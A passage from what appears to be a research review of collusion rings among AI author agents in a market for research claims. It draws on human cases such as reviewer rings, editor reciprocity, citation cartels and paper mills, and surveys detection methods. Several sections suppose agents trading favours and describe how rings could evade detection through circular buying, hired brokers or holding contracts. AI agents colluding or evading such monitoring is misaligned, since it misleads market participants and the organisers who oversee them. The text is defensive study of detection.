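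*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) treats regular intervals between posts as a sign of automation and irregular ones as a sign of human intervention. But a regular schedule does not show who chose the content. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners write configuration files that set their agents' beliefs, personalities and posting rules. An owner could use such a file to make two agents promote each other, and the agents would still post as regularly as any others.

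Most agents on Moltbook seldom returned each other's attention. Researchers measure this as reciprocity, the share of links between agents that are returned. Zhang and colleagues found a reciprocity of 4.1%, and *Form Without Function* (2026) found 3.3% in a larger dataset. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports a much higher 19.7%, which is still below the 30–70% seen in some human networks.

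A low reciprocity rate could arise because a few very active agents reply to thousands of others. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) accounts for this with a null model that shuffles the links but keeps each agent's number of links the same. Reciprocity was also lower than in the shuffled networks, so these agents evidently did not generally return attention. However, agents could trade votes without replying to each other, and a few small rings would barely change the site-wide average.

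Ratings of AI agents are closer to the prices that a ring would inflate. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a system for rating AI agents on public blockchains. The system's only built-in defence against self-review checks the address that submits the rating, so an owner can avoid this check by using another address. The study groups reviewers whose accounts were first funded by the same source. Some groups went through long lists of agents, giving them the same scores and labels. After the researchers removed the suspicious ratings, 78% of the affected agents on one blockchain and 87% on another had no valid ratings left.

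These groups show that people or programs already mass-produce support for AI agents where a rating may be worth having. But their shared funding suggests one party with many accounts, or possibly a paid service, rather than separate authors who take turns helping each other.

### Similar models without an exchange of favours

Copies of one model could support each other's claims without coordinating. They may share a blind spot, such as too much trust in one statistical method, and that method may appear in both the claims they write and the ones they buy. If five copies each give a claim an 80% chance when the evidence supports 30%, they will buy until the price reaches 80 cents. The final price and number of contracts would be the same as in the ring example.

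Outsiders may mistake these purchases for five separate judgements, as they may with a ring's purchases. If n buyers make equally large errors and each pair's errors have a correlation of r, the average of their estimates is only as accurate as the average from n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent buyers. Five buyers with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent buyers.

It is unclear whether similar models treat each other differently. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found no sign that same-model pairs colluded more than mixed pairs, but they cite earlier work by Papachristou and Yuan in which similarity could be the main factor in how language models chose partners in networks. Choosing a partner or an output level is a different task from judging a claim. A model that overrated work in its own style would inflate the prices of its copies' claims even if it did not know who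 had written them.

Members of a ring may have agreed to trade favours, or they may have learned in training to return support without any agreement. The table shows how both kinds of member, and copies that merely share a mistaken belief, should respond if someone changes the conditions.

| Change | Agreed favours | Learned reciprocity | Shared misjudgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A partner stops buying the agent's claims | Support falls | Support falls | No change |
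| The market hides who wrote each claim | Support falls, unless members mark their claims | Support falls, unless the agent recognises the author | No change |
| The owner deletes the agreement from prompts and memory | Support falls | No change | No change |

Settlement also affects copies and ring members differently. When one in ten claims is settled, copies that misjudge claims and have no outside reward lose 5.8 credits on each claim they push from 30 to 80 cents, so a shared budget of 1,000 credits would run out after about 170 claims. Ring members can continue because each push earns one of them 10 credits from outside. Copies that also receive outside rewards for their own claims could continue too, even though none intended to help the others.

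### An experiment on favour trading

Researchers could test this by putting six author agents into an LMSR market like the one described earlier, with b = 100. In each round, every agent would receive a dataset and write one claim about it. The organisers would generate the data, so they would know which claims were true and how likely each one was given the available evidence. Agents could not buy their own claims, could hold at most 45 contracts on anyone else's, and would earn 20 credits per unit of their own claim's final price. The market would end at a random time so that no agent could plan for the last round.

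The researchers would mainly compare markets with and without the outside reward. If prices were equally inflated in both, shared misjudgement would be a likelier explanation than collusion. The researchers could then change the settlement probability, mix models from several companies, hide buyers' names, or let agents send messages. They could measure how much support arises without any prospect of returned favours by telling agents to care only about the current round. To check whether the test can detect a known ring, they could tell agents to trade favours.

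The decisive step would use Tran and Yu's method. Researchers would copy a running market and, in the copy, stop one agent from buying a particular partner's claim. If the partner then bought fewer of the agent's later claims than in the original market, the partner's support depended on repayment. If the agent also lost more than it saved by not buying, the ring could enforce its arrangement.

Such a test would need many repetitions. In Keppo and colleagues' pricing game, a full run of 1,000 rounds took two to three days of computing. Running open models locally would make the comparison cleaner, because two copies of a market should then behave identically until the forced change. Tran and Yu found that unaltered copies gave the same answer in 94–98% of calls with models they ran themselves, but in only 23–45% with models on OpenAI's servers.

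## Documented rings in citation, reviewing and editing

Nobody has run that experiment on author agents, but human researchers have traded favours in reviewing, editing and citation. In some known cases, organisers investigated and confirmed the collusion. In others, the only evidence is a suspicious pattern, and the people who benefited deny any arrangement.

### Reviewers who ask for each other's papers

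Computer scientists publish much of their best work at large annual conferences. A big one may have 10,000 submissions and about 5,000 reviewers, and accept 15–25% of the papers. Reviewers do not see the authors' names. They read titles and abstracts and "bid" on papers they feel qualified to review, and the organisers try to respect those bids. Littman (2021), in *Collusion Rings Threaten the Integrity of Computer Science Research*, described how a ring at one AI conference got around the rules:

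1. The members write papers and submit them.
2. They tell each other their titles, so a member can recognise a partner's paper without seeing a name.
3. They hide their ties from the organisers and bid to review each other's papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts.
4. Members who get a partner's paper review it very favourably. They may also lobby the area chair, who oversees the reviews, in private.
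5. If they discover who the other reviewers are, they occasionally send threatening emails to those they think they can influence.
6. Some change their names on the conference website during the discussion, perhaps to avoid a reputation for supporting weak papers.

The conference's organisers discovered and documented the ring but had not published the details. Littman named neither the conference nor the members. His account is second-hand, but he saw no reason to doubt the organisers' conclusions.

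The scheme is practical because ring members tell each other the titles of their papers and then bid to review them. If organisers instead picked four of 5,000 reviewers at random for each paper, a particular partner would be assigned it less than once in 1,000 tries. Random assignment would not hinder a ring in a market for research claims, because traders choose what they buy.

Reviewers also disagree so often that a biased review praising a weak paper can pass for ordinary disagreement. In a 2014 test that Littman cites, two committees at a leading machine learning conference independently reviewed the same tenth of the submissions, and one committee rejected almost 60% of the papers that the other accepted. A ring's purchases could also be hard to spot in a market where honest traders hold very different views.

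Littman also hoped to help junior researchers whom senior ones had trapped into colluding. The earlier calculations assume that members support each other only while they benefit. A junior member who fears for their career may continue after that, which would make the ring more stable than calculated.

Another conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), manages its reviews on a website called OpenReview. On 27 November 2025, the organisers learned that a bug in the site exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs, which gave authors and reviewers a chance to find each other. OpenReview fixed the bug in about an hour, but someone had already collected the details of more than 10,000 papers, or 45% of the conference's papers, and circulated them. The next day, the organisers found that a commenter had publicly identified the reviewers of 600 papers.

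In *ICLR 2026 Response to Security Incident*, ICLR's organisers say they immediately heard of possible attempts at collusion between authors and reviewers. They also found that people who were neither authors nor reviewers had harassed several reviewers and offered them bribes. Some reports suggest that people may have exploited the bug behind the incident since 11 November. The organisers don't say how many attempts there were or whether any succeeded.

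The conference organizers stopped the discussions, gave every paper a new area chair, and restored all reviews and scores to their state before the discussion period. They banned the person who had spread the names and began rejecting the papers of anyone who had tried to collude.

A market that hides its buyers' names relies on the same kind of secrecy, and a leak could show authors whom to approach. The damage would also be harder to undo than at ICLR, which could go back to its saved reviews. A market would have to cancel trades by honest people who had reacted to the tainted prices.

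### Editors who accept each other's papers

Vitali Mindel and Raffaele Ciriello were studying why some business scholars publish so much when they noticed pairs of authors and editors who accepted each other's papers strikingly often. Retraction Watch's *‘Elite cohort’ of biz school scholars and editors scratch each others’ backs* (2025) describes the preprint of their study, which the *Journal of Business Ethics* published in 2026. They examined 1,585 articles published between 2010 and 2024 in two journals on the *Financial Times* list of 50 leading business titles. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Elite capture’ of top journals prompts ‘gatekeeping’ concerns* (2026), 54 people, or 2.4% of the contributors, wrote or co-wrote 788 of those articles.

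Both journals print the name of the editor who handled each article. Mindel and Ciriello used these names and other public records to check 946 ties between the 54 authors and their editors. Half of the ties had at least one definite conflict of interest, such as a coauthored paper, and another 11.6% had a possible one. In the preprint, about 40% of the pairs had accepted each other's papers. The published version also identifies 43 likely cases of "future reciprocity", in which an editor accepted an author's paper and that author later accepted one of the editor's.

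These records cannot show that anyone agreed to trade favours. Journals recruit editors from among their most productive authors, so some pairs would handle each other's papers by chance. Editors are named only on published articles, so the records omit any papers that an editor rejected despite a tie to the author. But papers with conflicts of interest received fewer citations, which the research-integrity sleuth Dorothy Bishop took as a sign of lower quality.

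Journal editors disagreed about the findings. Marc Gruber, the outgoing editor of the *Academy of Management Journal*, told Retraction Watch that the preprint showed a "deliberate quest to identify some wrongdoing". Kris Byron, who edits the *Academy of Management Review*, called the results "especially concerning". Mindel and Ciriello named no authors, editors or journals, so outsiders cannot check individual cases and the people involved have had no specific accusation to answer.

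A taskforce of the Association for Information Systems found more risk from conflicts of interest in its field than the association would like, but less than the surrounding discussion had implied. Its report, AIS (2026), followed complaints in an unnamed paper that some authors had sent to the association's president. The taskforce stressed that a conflict does not prove that anyone benefited, since the decision might have been the same without it.

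The taskforce also explained how editors can end up handling each other's papers without planning to. A chief editor assigns editor A's paper to editor B while A is handling a paper by B, and the submission software gives no warning. If the two papers are at different journals, neither journal can see the exchange. Authors who traded on two markets could likewise receive a favour on one and repay it on the other, and neither organiser would see both favours.

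Some business schools pay five-figure bonuses for an article in a journal on the *Financial Times* list, sometimes up to 22% of annual base salary. Ciriello told *Times Higher Education* that conflicts were much rarer in journals outside the list. That fits the idea that larger rewards encourage more favour trading, but the two groups of journals may differ in other ways.

*The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly* (Richardson and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence of deliberate coordination. The researchers analysed retractions, editorial records and duplicated images, and found networks of editors and authors who cooperate to publish papers without normal review. Brokers connect the people in these networks. Luís Amaral, the study's senior author, explained in a SciTechDaily article that a broker needs someone to write a paper,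 people willing to pay to be its authors, and an editor who will accept it. Customers can also pay to have their own papers accepted after a sham review.

The broker's fee replaces a returned favour, so an editor who is paid for each acceptance need not care whether the author can ever help in return.

### A disputed citation network

Thippa Reddy Gadekallu, a computer scientist at Zhejiang A&F University in China, has an h-index of 75, meaning 75 of his papers have at least 75 citations each. An extra citation raises this index only if it helps a paper reach the threshold. An author who wanted to inflate it would therefore direct citations to papers just below the threshold, much as a ring facing a cut-off grant would choose claims just below the cut-off price.

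*A researcher's unusually high h-index gives a window into an expansive citation network* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the researcher's h-index rose from 10 in 2019 to 69 in 2022, with gains of 17, 23 and 19 points in successive years. John Ioannidis, an extraordinarily prolific researcher, gained 16 points in his best year.

Reviewers whom Gadekallu chose while acting as an editor allegedly asked authors to cite him and his collaborators. María de los Ángeles Oviedo-García, an economist at the University of Seville, first set out the evidence in a guest post on the blog For Better Science (2025). By her count, reviewers recommended Gadekallu's work 35 times and his co-authors' work 79 times in 31 public review reports.

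Hung-Wen Chiu, a biomedical engineer in Taiwan, described one such review to Retraction Watch. In April 2021 he submitted a paper on medical images to the journal *PLOS One*, which assigned it to Gadekallu. Two reviewers returned brief, generic comments, but both wanted Chiu to cite two articles by Gadekallu and two by one of his collaborators. One reviewer linked to the collaborator's profile and told Chiu to "cite related papers". Chiu thought none of the four articles was particularly relevant, but he cited one, and Gadekallu accepted the paper five days after receiving the revisions.

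Gadekallu admits that he often relied on collaborators as reviewers, but "categorically" denies any coordination, pressure or exchange over citations. In a reply beneath the article, a commenter who appears to be Gadekallu calls the choice of reviewers a mistake in judgement. He says that other researchers had declined or not answered, and that he told authors to add suggested references only if they found them useful. A collaborator contacted by Retraction Watch also denied being part of a citation ring.

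The reply's objection is reasonable: citation requests could produce perhaps a few hundred citations, while his papers have thousands. Fisch (2026), in *Uncovering a “citation ring”*, puts the total above 23,000. The 114 recorded occasions would explain very little of that, even if each led to several citations. Most review reports are private, so nobody knows how many other requests there were. Many of his papers are also surveys of fast-growing fields, which can attract many citations honestly.

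The public reports show that his chosen reviewers repeatedly asked for citations that benefited him or his co-authors, but not that anyone had agreed to this or that it caused most of his rise. *PLOS One* removed him from its editorial board in October 2024, three and a half years after Chiu's submission, and its publisher was still investigating in May 2026. Journals have retracted four of his own papers, which he describes as isolated anomalies.

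### Citations that come with a purchased paper

Paper mills are businesses that produce fake or recycled research articles and sell places on the author list. Buyers don't need to know anyone in the trade. Il Foglio's *The market for scientific authorship. What are ‘paper mills’?* (2026) describes how journalists at an Estonian broadcaster invented an IT specialist and messaged seven sellers who advertised on Facebook. Five replied within half an hour. The journalists received more than twenty offers, priced from $200 to $800, and one seller said payment was due only after a journal accepted the paper. The dataset *BuyTheBy* (2026) contains 18,710 such advertisements, with 51,812 dated prices.

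Adrian Barnett, Baptiste Scancar and colleagues suspect that paper mills also supply citations. In a study published as a preprint in 2026 and later in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, they examined 33,159 articles from 20 cancer journals and flagged 4,085 whose titles and abstracts resembled those of retracted paper-mill articles. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) reports that the flagged articles received 50–100% more citations than the others within one to three years, but had fewer readers. Most of their citations came from other flagged articles. Barnett's explanation, quoted on SoylentNews, is that a researcher who buys a paper gets citations to it "as part of the bargain".

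Xu (许, 2026), writing in *China Science Daily*, reports that flagged articles supplied 57% of the citations to two journals, *Molecular Cancer* and the *Journal of Experimental & Clinical Cancer Research*. These articles may have raised the second journal's two-year citation rate by 10–21% a year. The journals' publisher is reviewing the findings.

The flags do not prove fraud. Adam Day, founder of the data company Clear Skies, notes that earlier work found the classifier sometimes flagged genuine papers. If it flagged 4% of genuine articles here, about 1,200 flags would be false, more than a quarter of all flags. Barnett accepts that some flagged articles are genuine but says the sample is large enough for the general pattern to hold.

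A large sample helps offset random mistakes, but these may not be random. Genuine articles on the topics that paper mills favour would use similar wording and have good reason to cite each other. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (2026) flagged 36% of cancer papers from China and 2% of those from the United States, so regional writing habits might matter too. But a shared topic does not easily explain why articles with more citations would have fewer readers.

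Retraction records provide a check that does not depend on wording. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) reports that papers citing a paper-mill retraction had 17.8 times the risk of later retraction. Papers citing any retracted paper had 8.8 times the risk, but only about three times when compared with papers from the same journal and year. Part of the remaining link may exist because investigators follow citations from one bad paper to the next.

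Someone can also fabricate the citing papers without selling them. Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, opened a paper that had recently cited her and found a reworded copy of her own preprint. According to The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations*, she and her co-authors, Grischa Liebel and Sebastian Baltes, then discovered that the copy's six listed authors did not exist. Its text read as if a language model had rephrased the original, and many of its references were unrelated to the subject.

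Liebel looked at a 2025 conference paper by the researcher who gained most from those references. All but four of its 91 citations came from preprint servers. He found 15 fakes on one of these servers, SSRN, that cited the paper. He traced their originals by searching for distinctive terms that a language model would be unlikely to change. SSRN has removed all 15.

The researcher denies involvement. He says he noticed the abnormal citations in November 2025 and asked the servers to withdraw the papers, and he suspects that someone impersonated him. A second researcher who gained citations also denies involvement and asked SSRN to remove one of the papers. Nobody has established who uploaded the papers. Liebel and Baltes point out that anyone could use the same method to discredit a colleague.

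If one person wrote all the fakes, they resemble Sybil identities more than a ring. In a market, a rival could also frame an author by bidding up the author's claim, though this would put the rival's own money at risk.

### Rings that nobody finds

Chance played a large part in these discoveries. O'Brien happened to check who had cited her, and Mindel and Ciriello were studying something else. Rings that left fewer traces are missing from the record. The record also lacks rings that collapsed early because members took favours without returning them, so case reports cannot show how often such bargains fail or how long a typical ring lasts.

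Official records have the same gap. Anton Sokolov, a doctoral student at Tallinn University of Technology, examined nearly 15,000 retraction records in computer science and found that authorship violations accounted for less than 2%. He told ERR News that a notice reflects what the publisher could prove, so it is a poor guide to how often people sell authorship. Software cannot yet fill the gap reliably. *Mind the detection gap* (2026), by the publisher Frontiers, compared three commercial tools on more than 37,000 submissions. At least one tool flagged 8,649 of them, but all three flagged only 396.

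Most suspected paper-mill articles have not been retracted. Journals had retracted about 8,600 of some 30,000, or 28.7%, according to figures from Richardson and colleagues reported by Science Chronicle (2025). The number of suspected articles doubles every 1.5 years, while the number of retracted articles doubles every 3.3 years.

People who report misconduct can face penalties. Retraction Watch (2025) noted that a court convicted a sleuth of defamation months before a computing society withdrew works for "citation falsification."

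### The same favours in a claims market

Favours in publishing can bring in far more than they cost. In a series on scientific fraud, Dominy describes an alleged paper mill that placed 120 articles in 56 journals. According to a preprint, the gains were equivalent to more than $117 million, much of it research funding for the 312 scientists involved. The table compares the cost of such favours with that of buying a partner's contracts.

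| Favour | Cost to the giver | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Citing a partner's paper | Almost nothing | The citation and who made it |
| Reviewing it favourably | Some time | Nothing, unless the journal publishes reviews |
| Accepting it as an editor | A place in the journal | Nothing, unless the journal names its editors |
| Buying its contracts, every claim settled | 58 credits | The trade, and the buyer if names are public |
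| Buying its contracts, one claim in ten settled and the rest refunded | 5.8 credits | The same |

(The last two rows use the earlier example, in which a ring pushes a price from 30 to 80 cents.)

If one claim in ten is settled, a broker could sell the push for anything between what it costs to carry out and the 10 credits it earns the author. Like the paper-mill seller, the broker could ask for payment only after the claim's price had risen. The hired buyers would need no claims of their own and wouldn't have to wait their turn, so a search of the trading record for returned favours would find none.

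Authors can also trade favours indirectly. According to an article on For Better Science, participants in citation trading receive citations from one group and give them to another, which is less conspicuous than two authors citing each other. Suppose 11 author agents sit in a circle and each buys contracts on the claims of the next five. Every claim then has five buyers, as in the ring of six, but no two agents buy each other's claims.

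Buying in a circle disguises the collusion but makes cheating harder to punish. If a neighbour stops buying an agent's claim, the agent cannot retaliate by withholding support, because it was never buying that neighbour's claim. The members need a broker or a shared record to know whom to exclude.

Slow sanctions would help such a ring survive. A member might gain 4.2 credits a round from favours and give each round 0.9 times the weight of the one before. If the organiser caught the member after one round, a fine of about 5 credits would cancel the gain. The fine would have to be about 78 credits after ten rounds and about 303 after twenty, because past gains have built up and the member gives less weight to a distant fine. If an author agent could finish twenty rounds in an afternoon, investigators would have far less time than the three and a half years between Chiu's submission and the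 editor's removal.

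## Detecting rings in citation, bidding and trading records

An organiser would like to find rings early, because the fine needed to cancel a ring's gains grows the longer it runs unnoticed. But mutual support alone proves little, because researchers who work on the same problem cite each other, volunteer to review each other's papers, and would probably buy each other's claims. A detection method has to estimate how much support shared interests would produce, then look for groups whose members support each other more than that. Researchers have tried this with citations, reviewers' bids and trades, usually without knowing for certain who was colluding.

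### Journals that cite each other too much

A journal's impact factor is roughly the average number of citations its recent papers receive in a year. The company Clarivate ranks journals by this figure in its Journal Citation Reports (JCR) and suspends some that inflate it, including pairs in which one journal cites the other excessively. In *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks*, Kojaku, Livan and Masuda (2021) tested whether an algorithm could find such groups from citation data alone. They named it CIDRE, after the citation donors and recipients it looks for.

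They used the database Microsoft Academic Graph to build a network of 48,821 journals for each year from 2000 to 2019. An arrow from journal A to journal B counts the citations that A's papers gave that year to papers B had published in the previous two years, which are the ones that count towards the impact factor. CIDRE then works in four steps:

1. Estimate the expected citations. The null model sorts journals into blocks that cite in similar ways and roughly match research fields. It expects more citations from A to B if A cites a lot, if B receives many citations, and if A's block often cites B's block.
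2. Keep only the excessive arrows. The number of citations must be too large to put down to chance, after a correction for testing so many arrows at once. More than half of A's citations to B must also fall within the two-year window.
3. Score each journal. Its donor score is the share of all the citations it gives that are excessive and go to other members of the group. Its recipient score is the same share of the citations it receives.
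4. Start with every journal in the group, remove those with both scores below 15%, recalculate, and repeat until nothing changes. The remaining journals fall into separate connected groups, and CIDRE reports those with more than 50 internal citations.

In symbols, the expected number of citations from A to B is:

(A's citations given × B's citations received × citations from A's block to B's block) / (all citations A's block gives × all citations B's block receives)

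For example, suppose A gives 1,000 citations in a year and B, in the same block, receives 2,000. The block gives and receives 100,000 citations in total, and 80,000 of them are internal. Under the null model, the expected number of citations from A to B is 16. If the actual number is 200, the excess is far beyond chance, and the arrow from A to B alone gives A a donor score of 20%.

CIDRE found 184 groups between 2010 and 2019, with an average of four journals each. JCR had suspended 46 pairs of journals, and Kojaku and colleagues merged overlapping pairs to get 22 groups. CIDRE found 12 of the 22 in at least one year, and 11 of them by the year of the suspension. Three standard algorithms for finding communities in networks found none of the 22, even when the researchers set two of them to detect very small communities.

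Some of the misses came from gaps in the data. In one suspended group, the suspicious citations came from two papers that journals later retracted and the database left out. When the researchers put the papers back, CIDRE found the group. A market would not have this problem with its own trades, since it needs a complete record of them to pay people.

The comparison with JCR is not fully independent. JCR's criteria also include the share of a journal's citations that come from one donor, and Kojaku and colleagues chose the 15% threshold because every suspended recipient had received at least that share. A suspension also does not prove that two journals had an agreement. So the result shows that CIDRE often flags the same journals as a similar rule, and sometimes flags them earlier.

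JCR had never suspended 159 of the 184 groups. In 93 of those, a single paper or author made more than a fifth of the citations within the group. One group consisted of a literary journal and seven others that it cited in its annual bibliography. Without that bibliography, the impact factors of the seven would have been at least 57% lower. In another group, two crystallography journals required authors who used a particular program to cite the paper describing it. Both patterns can arise without an exchange of favours.

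Other cases are harder to judge. Two surgical journals required authors to cite reporting guidelines published in a third. The guidelines' author was managing editor of both the third journal and one of the two that required the citation, and those two journals shared 79 editors. Kojaku and colleagues recommend using CIDRE to support expert judgement, not to make decisions automatically.

The separate donor score helps detect rings that avoid direct exchanges. A donor can belong to a group without receiving anything back, so the same method could detect a broker's hired buyers, or authors arranged in a circle who each support only the next few.

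### Closed groups of authors and papers

Spanakis, Alexandrou and Spinellis (2026), in *Citation Cliques in Low Impact Journals*, matched 9,431 authors who published mainly in low-impact journals with authors from high-impact journals who worked in the same broad subject and had similar recent h-indices. The low-impact authors cited their co-authors 6.7 times as often and had 4.7 times the rate of returned citations. Both behaviours were still rare. The average co-author citation rate was 0.004 in the low-impact group and 0.0006 in the high-impact group.

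They flagged individual authors as unusual only if they met two criteria. First, an isolation forest, an algorithm that measures how easily random splits separate one data point from the rest, had to rate the author as an anomaly. Second, the author had to score more than four standard deviations above the high-impact group on a measure of closed citing, which combined co-author citations, returned citations, membership of tight groups and concentration on a few recipients. Of the 277 authors who met both criteria, 93.5% were from the low-impact group.

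That percentage does not measure how well the method finds collusion, because the researchers had no list of authors who had agreed to trade citations. The method's design also partly determines the percentage, because the researchers gave the most weight to the features that best separated the two groups and used the high-impact group as the standard of normal behaviour. They say that their labels do not imply misconduct.

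The largest connected group of outliers had 23 members. Most citations within the group went from authors at the edge to a few in the centre, and far fewer went the other way. A search limited to pairs who cite each other might have missed it.

Gupta, Udandarao and Bandi (2026), in *Trust-Aware Citation Cartel Ranking in Scholarly Knowledge Graphs*, tried to take account of why one paper cites another. A citation for a borrowed method is better evidence of influence than one in a list of background reading. They had a language model sort 205,897 citations between computer science papers into six kinds, then trained a smaller model to imitate it and labelled about two million citations. They ranked communities of papers by the average of six measures:

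- how densely the papers cite each other
- how far their internal citations exceed the expected number
- how many of these citations are mutual
- how many are superficial, meaning background or ceremonial
- whether papers with similar numbers of links cite each other
- how far the papers fall in a ranking of influence when superficial citations count for less

The top community has 1,079 papers and 8,603 internal citations, 254 times the expected number. Of the labelled internal citations, 64% are superficial, compared with 58% of all the citations that Gupta and colleagues labelled, so their purpose hardly sets this community apart. The second-ranked community has 22,125 papers, so it looks more like a research field than a ring.

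Gupta and colleagues did not compare their ranking with any known cartels. The smaller model matched the larger one's labels 77.5% of the time, but this measures agreement between the two models rather than with human readers. They also compared their ranking with simpler ones to show that it adds something. A random ranking shared six of their top ten communities, so overlap with the top ten is a weak test. They offer the list as a queue for human auditors, but the evidence does not yet show that an auditor who started at the top would find more misconduct than one who started elsewhere.

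### Rings planted in reviewers' bids

Researchers who have no confirmed rings to look for can plant their own in the data. Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) did this with two datasets of reviewers' bids in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*. In Littman's account, ring members used bids to get assigned to review one another's papers.

| | AAMAS | S2ORC |
|---|---|---|
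| Source of bids | Real bids from a 2021 AI conference | Simulated bids, built to resemble a 2016 conference |
| Papers | 526 | 2,446 |
| Reviewers | 596 | 2,483 |
| Reviewers who had written at least one of the papers | 398 | 984 |

They picked a group of these reviewer-authors at random and added bids among them until the group reached a chosen density. They measured density in two ways. Pair density is the share of possible links in which one member bids on at least one paper by another. Bid density is the share of all possible bids by members on members' papers. For each size and density they planted 50 rings, then ran several algorithms that look for unusually dense groups, including two that other researchers had used against fraud on social media and shopping sites. They gave the algorithms the bids and the authorships but not the size of the ring.

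S2ORC contained honest groups of four reviewers who had all bid on every one of each other's papers, and AAMAS had honest groups of five with a bid density of 80%. An organiser who relied on density could not tell a small ring from groups like these.

Every algorithm also failed to find planted rings of 8 to 12 reviewers with a pair density of 100%, even though no honest group of that size in AAMAS was that dense. The algorithms are not given the ring's size, so they need a rule for whether a small, very dense group is more suspicious than a larger, looser one. One standard method, which looks for the group with the highest average number of links per member, kept returning far too many people.

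Jecmen and colleagues scored each algorithm's answer by dividing the number of ring members it correctly named by the number of people who were named, in the ring, or both. For a ring of ten who bid on all of each other's papers, the best algorithm averaged 31%. An answer that named ten people, five of them in the ring, would have scored 33%. Larger rings were easier to detect, and two algorithms did very well on the AAMAS data once a ring had at least 20 members and a bid density of at least 80%.

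Rings that escaped detection still benefited. In the AAMAS data, a ring of 16 with a bid density of 80% got 30% of its papers assigned to at least one fellow member, compared with about 7% under random assignment, and 54% of its members benefited. In the S2ORC data, a ring of 14 with a pair density of 80% got 22% of its papers assigned to at least one fellow member, and 35% of its members benefited.

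The real figures could be better or worse. The study treats all the original bids as honest, and reviewers at the AAMAS conference could withhold theirs, as anyone with something to hide probably did. The planted members also came from anywhere in the conference. A real ring might come from a single speciality, where dense bidding is normal, and be harder to detect. But organisers have information the algorithms did not use, such as how closely each paper resembles the reviewer's own work. Jecmen and colleagues recommend investigating each alarm thoroughly by hand before acting on it.

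The ring of six from the earlier examples is smaller than most rings these algorithms missed. But a market's operators can track the same traders over hundreds of claims, while a conference collects bids only once.

### Accounts that trade in closed clusters

Polymarket is a prediction market where people trade in cryptocurrency. For most of its history it charged no fees and did not check who its users were, and many of them expected it to eventually give free tokens to its most active traders. This gave them a reason to wash trade, which means trading between jointly owned or colluding accounts without changing anyone's real position.

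Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, a study from Columbia University, analysed every trade in the site's order book from November 2022 to 12 October 2025. That came to 67.7 million trades by 1.33 million accounts. Wash traders want to reuse their money, so they keep closing their positions, for example by selling everything they have just bought. Honest traders do this too, but wash traders do it mostly with each other. The method has three steps:

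1. Give each account a starting score between 0 and 1. This is the share of its trading volume in markets where it closed a position at least once.
2. Replace the score with the average of two numbers: the starting score, and the average current score of the accounts it traded with, weighted by how much it traded with each. Repeat until the scores settle.
3. In each market, look for a cut-off between 0.80 and 0.99 that separates a group of high scorers who rarely trade with anyone else. Flag the trades between accounts above the cut-off. If no cut-off separates them well enough, flag nothing.

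An account's final score is ½(x₀ + x̄), where x₀ is its starting score and x̄ is the average final score of its trading partners. Two accounts that always close their positions and trade only with each other therefore score 1. An honest dealer may also close every position but trade only with people who buy and hold. If those people trade only with the dealer, the dealer's final score is 2/3 and theirs is 1/3, both well below the cut-off.

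The method flagged 24.2% of all contracts ever traded on the site. The share was 45% in sports markets, 17% in election markets, 12% in politics markets and 3% in cryptocurrency markets. It fell from almost 60% of weekly volume in December 2024 to less than 5% the following May, then rose to about 20% in October 2025. Fewer than 10% of markets had any flagged trades.

These shares are based on the number of contracts traded, not their dollar value. One cluster of about 43,000 accounts traded 188 million contracts, but these were worth only about $1 million in total because each traded at a fraction of a cent.

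Sirolly and colleagues had no confirmed cases to measure errors against, but they found clusters of accounts that sent each other money directly or had similar names, and so were probably under common control. In one network of 1,028 accounts linked by such transfers, the method flagged 99.9% of the trades between members. It flagged none in another cluster, of 1,816 accounts, where the central account always held a reserve of contracts while it traded and so did not repeatedly close its position. Sirolly and colleagues expect more traders to copy such tricks if an exchange starts using their method.

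Other studies of Polymarket get very different figures because they count different things. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) flags a trade only if an account traded with itself, or if two accounts swapped sides almost immediately. In its 600 markets, the median share of such trades was 0.97%, which it calls a lower bound. Wash trading could still make up a much larger share of total volume if most of it takes place in a minority of markets. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) excludes buyers who do most of their trading with a few other accounts. That rule covers 17.7% of accounts but only 3.9% of the money paid. An account that has traded once, with one partner, fits this rule automatically, so many of those accounts may be harmless.

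Testing methods against confirmed cases can change which ones look reliable. In *Direct Evidence of Bitcoin Wash Trading*, Aloosh and Li worked with leaked records from Mt. Gox, a defunct bitcoin exchange, which showed when the same account was on both sides of a trade. They used these records to check several statistical tests that other researchers had applied to exchanges without such data. Most of the tests were useful, but those based on how often very large trades occur led to the opposite conclusion.

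### What a ring in a claims market leaves behind

The Polymarket method would not find the ring from the earlier examples. In an LMSR market, everyone trades with the automated market maker, so two members of a ring never trade with each other. They can also hold their contracts until settlement, and the method gives a trader who only buys a starting score of zero. Even on Polymarket, where traders do trade with each other, the method flagged no more than about 2% of the weekly volume from accounts that only bought.

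*Coordinated Sniper Cohorts on Pump.fun* (Kamat, 2026) studies a market that works more like an LMSR. Pump.fun is a site where people launch crypto tokens, and buyers trade with an automated pricing formula. Kamat linked two accounts whenever both were among the first ten buyers of the same token, kept the pairs that coincided at least three times, and joined overlapping pairs into groups. A correction notice in October 2026 withdrew all the numerical results because many of the recorded purchases were really sales and most real purchases were missing. The method could still work with sound data, but it needs a better baseline than a fixed minimum of three, because busy traders in a small market will buy the same things far more often than that by chance.

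A claims market also knows something that pump.fun's trading records do not show, namely whose reward each purchase helps. No known study has tried the following test on such a market, but CIDRE supplies most of its parts:

1. Draw an arrow from each trader to each author whose claims the trader bought. The arrow's weight is the number of that author's claims on which the trader ended up holding more "confirmed" than "not confirmed" contracts.
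2. Estimate the expected weight from the trader's total purchases in each field and the share of the field's claims that the author wrote.
3. Keep the arrows that exceed this by more than chance allows, given how many arrows there are.
4. Look for groups of donors and recipients among the remaining arrows, whether or not the favours go both ways.
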